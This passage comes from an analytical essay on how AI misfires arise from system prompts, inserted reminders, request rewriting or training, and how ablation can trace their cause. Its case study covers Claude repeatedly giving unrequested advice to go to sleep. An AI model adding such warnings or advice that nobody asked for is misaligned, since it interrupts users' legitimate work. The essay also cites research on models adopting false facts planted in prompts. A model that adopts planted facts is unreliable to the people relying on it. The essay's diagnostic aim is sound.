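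**As inserted policy text,** the guideline needs a trigger, such as a classifier that looks for symptoms. The novelist might write eleven chapters without trouble and then get medical advice in the twelfth, when the captain collapses. The pathologist could set off the reminder with nearly every message. Someone who is seriously ill but writes only "I've not been myself lately" might not set it off at all. The malware and long-conversation reminders support the prediction that a crude trigger will fire for the wrong people. The model might obey this text more strictly than a system prompt, but that is uncertain because the main evidence is the SCOPE experiment.

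A reminder can cause more misfires than a system prompt even though it reaches fewer requests. Nobody has measured the real rates, but suppose that, of 10,000 messages, 300 describe the symptoms of someone who needs advice and another 300 describe those of characters, animals or a professional's patients. The system prompt reaches all 10,000, and if the model wrongly applies it to one in ten of the second group, there are 30 misfires. A classifier that detects 90% of each group triggers 540 reminders, 270 of them for the second group. If the model wrongly applies one in five of those 270 because the reminder is right beside the message, there are 54 misfires.

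**As a trained guideline,** the rule's scope would depend on the example conversations. If they include no vets or novelists, the model may learn to connect words such as "vomiting" and "blood" with the recommendation. It could then tell the vet to take the spaniel to a vet. Xue and colleagues' work on refusal triggers supports this prediction. More speculatively, the model might also start recommending lawyers and accountants more often, if the examples taught it to defer to professionals in general. The habit would also appear in the pathologist's laboratory software if it runs on the same model.

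The table compares the routes more generally.

| | System prompt | Request rewriting | Inserted policy text | Trained guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests reached | All requests in the product | All requests the rewriter handles | Those that follow the trigger, and often later ones | All requests in every product that uses the model |
| What triggers the rule | The model's reading of the request | The rewriter's reading of the request | Software or a classifier, then the model's reading | Resemblance to the training examples |
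| Whether the user can see it | Only if the company publishes it or someone extracts it | Rarely, though some developers can read the rewritten request | Rarely, though it may show up in displayed reasoning | No, because there is no text to see |
| Whether the user can correct it | Often, by explaining, unless the model ranks the rule higher | Sometimes, by adding detail to the request | Sometimes, until the text arrives again | Partly, with a contrary instruction |
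| How fast the company can withdraw it | Hours | Hours | Hours | About a day to restore an older model, or much longer to retrain |
| How a misfire typically looks | An irrelevant remark, or a change of style in many answers | Unrequested details in the result | A sudden change partway through, or repeated interruptions | The same odd habit in unrelated products |

These withdrawal times don't include the time the company takes to find the cause. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt in one night but took months to trace the goblins to a training reward.

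### Finding the route responsible

How a misfire looks is only a clue to which route caused it, because a company may use several routes for the same purpose. Anthropic, for example, uses both its system prompt and training to shape how Claude responds to people who mention suicide or self-harm. If one of those responses misfired, either the prompt or the training could be responsible.

The basic test is ablation, which Anthropic used to find the effect of Claude Code's word limits. It involves running the same requests many times with and without the suspected text. Replacing the text with neutral text of the same length is better than deleting it, because length can also affect a model's behaviour. If the misfire stops, the text was at least part of the cause. If it continues, something else can produce it, such as training or another line with the same effect.

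Outsiders can sometimes run this test too. Anthropic publishes the system prompt for Claude's apps and doesn't include it in the API, so a developer can send the same conversation to the same model with and without that prompt. Outsiders couldn't do this for Gemini's image generation in 2024, because Google hadn't published its instructions.

Another test is to look for the misfire in other products that use the same model. If it appears under several unrelated system prompts, training is the more likely cause, but if it appears in only one product, the first thing to check is the text in that product. If one prompt produces the same fault in models from different companies, the prompt is probably the cause.

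For a trained habit, the equivalent of deleting a line is removing some of the training data and retraining the model. Murray and colleagues did this after finding that Tülu 3 rejected true statements about inventors. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he hadn't invented it. The training data contained about 250 examples that corrected false premises, such as a question about when James Watt invented the aeroplane. Removing them reduced the fault, and so did adding questions with true premises. Only people with access to the training data can run such a test.

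If a model's reasoning refers to a reminder that the user didn't write, the product may well have inserted one. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the prompt of a small Qwen model. When the model went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as its source, either in its answer or in its reasoning. If the reasoning mentions no reminder, that is much weaker evidence that none was inserted, because Sutradhar and Roger were able to train the model to mention its source less often.

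Murray and colleagues found that system prompts can suppress habits that come from training. So if adding a line to the prompt stops a behaviour, that doesn't mean the prompt caused the behaviour.

### Why Claude told people to go to sleep

In the spring of 2026, hundreds of people reported that Claude kept telling them to go to bed. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a reply to one user that began "Now go to sleep again" and added that this was the third time that night. Another user often got the advice at about 8:30 in the morning. Some people found it thoughtful and others annoying.

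Advice to rest is welcome when someone says they have been awake for two days, but it misfires when someone has just started work. People disagreed about why Claude gave such misplaced advice. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, thought Claude might be repeating a phrase from its training data. Leo Derikiants, who runs an AI research lab, suggested a hidden system prompt or a nearly full context window. The website Noqta blamed a passage on wellbeing in the system prompt together with the long-conversation reminder. Each explanation predicts a different result if someone replays the same conversations under controlled conditions.

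| Suspected cause | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Use the programming interface, with and without the published prompt | The advice appears mainly with the prompt |
| Inserted reminder | Add the reminder to some conversations and neutral text of equal length to others | The advice starts after the reminder |
| Nearly full context window | Vary the length, with no prompt or reminder | The advice becomes more common as the window fills |
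| Trained habit | Use short conversations with no prompt or reminder, on several models | The advice still appears, at rates that depend on the model |

Nobody appears to have published these tests, but the reports provide some indirect evidence. Glitchwire describes a user who was just getting started when Claude told them they had "done enough for today." If the conversation was also new, neither a full context window nor a long-conversation reminder could explain that reply.

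*Claude's "Go to Sleep" Bug Explained*, a post on a site for programmers, describes the advice in three models (Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) and offers a fix for Claude Code and the programming interface as well as the app. If developers using the interface had the problem too, the app's system prompt can't be the only cause. But the post isn't a controlled test, and those developers' own prompts may have encouraged the advice.

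The timing is weaker evidence. A user quoted by Glitchwire said the advice "was never a thing before 4.6". A new model can arrive with a new system prompt, so the date doesn't show which of the two caused it. However, the prompt for Opus 4.5 already contained most of the reminder's rules on wellbeing. If those rules were enough to produce the advice, people should have noticed it earlier.

Anthropic's response also suggests that the behaviour came from training. Sam McAllister, a member of its staff, called the behaviour a "bit of a character tic" in a short post on X and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. If a line in the system prompt had been responsible, Anthropic could have removed it without waiting for a new model. But McAllister didn't explain the cause, so the post doesn't establish that training was responsible.

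We therefore think, with moderate confidence, that a trained habit is the best explanation. The system prompt or the reminder could still have made the advice more frequent. To find out, someone could run 300 conversations under each condition in the table. If the advice never appeared in the 300 with no prompt or reminder, its true rate there would probably be below 1%, and the case for training would be much weaker. If it appeared in 2% of those and 6% of the ones with the prompt, training and the prompt would probably both be contributing.

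The programmers' post recommends adding one line to the prompt: "Do not comment on the user's sleep, energy, or wellbeing". The post reports that this reliably stops the advice, but as with Murray and colleagues' examples, that doesn't identify the cause. The line also has no exceptions, so taken literally, it would stop Claude from expressing concern about a user who hasn't slept for three days and has begun to hear voices.
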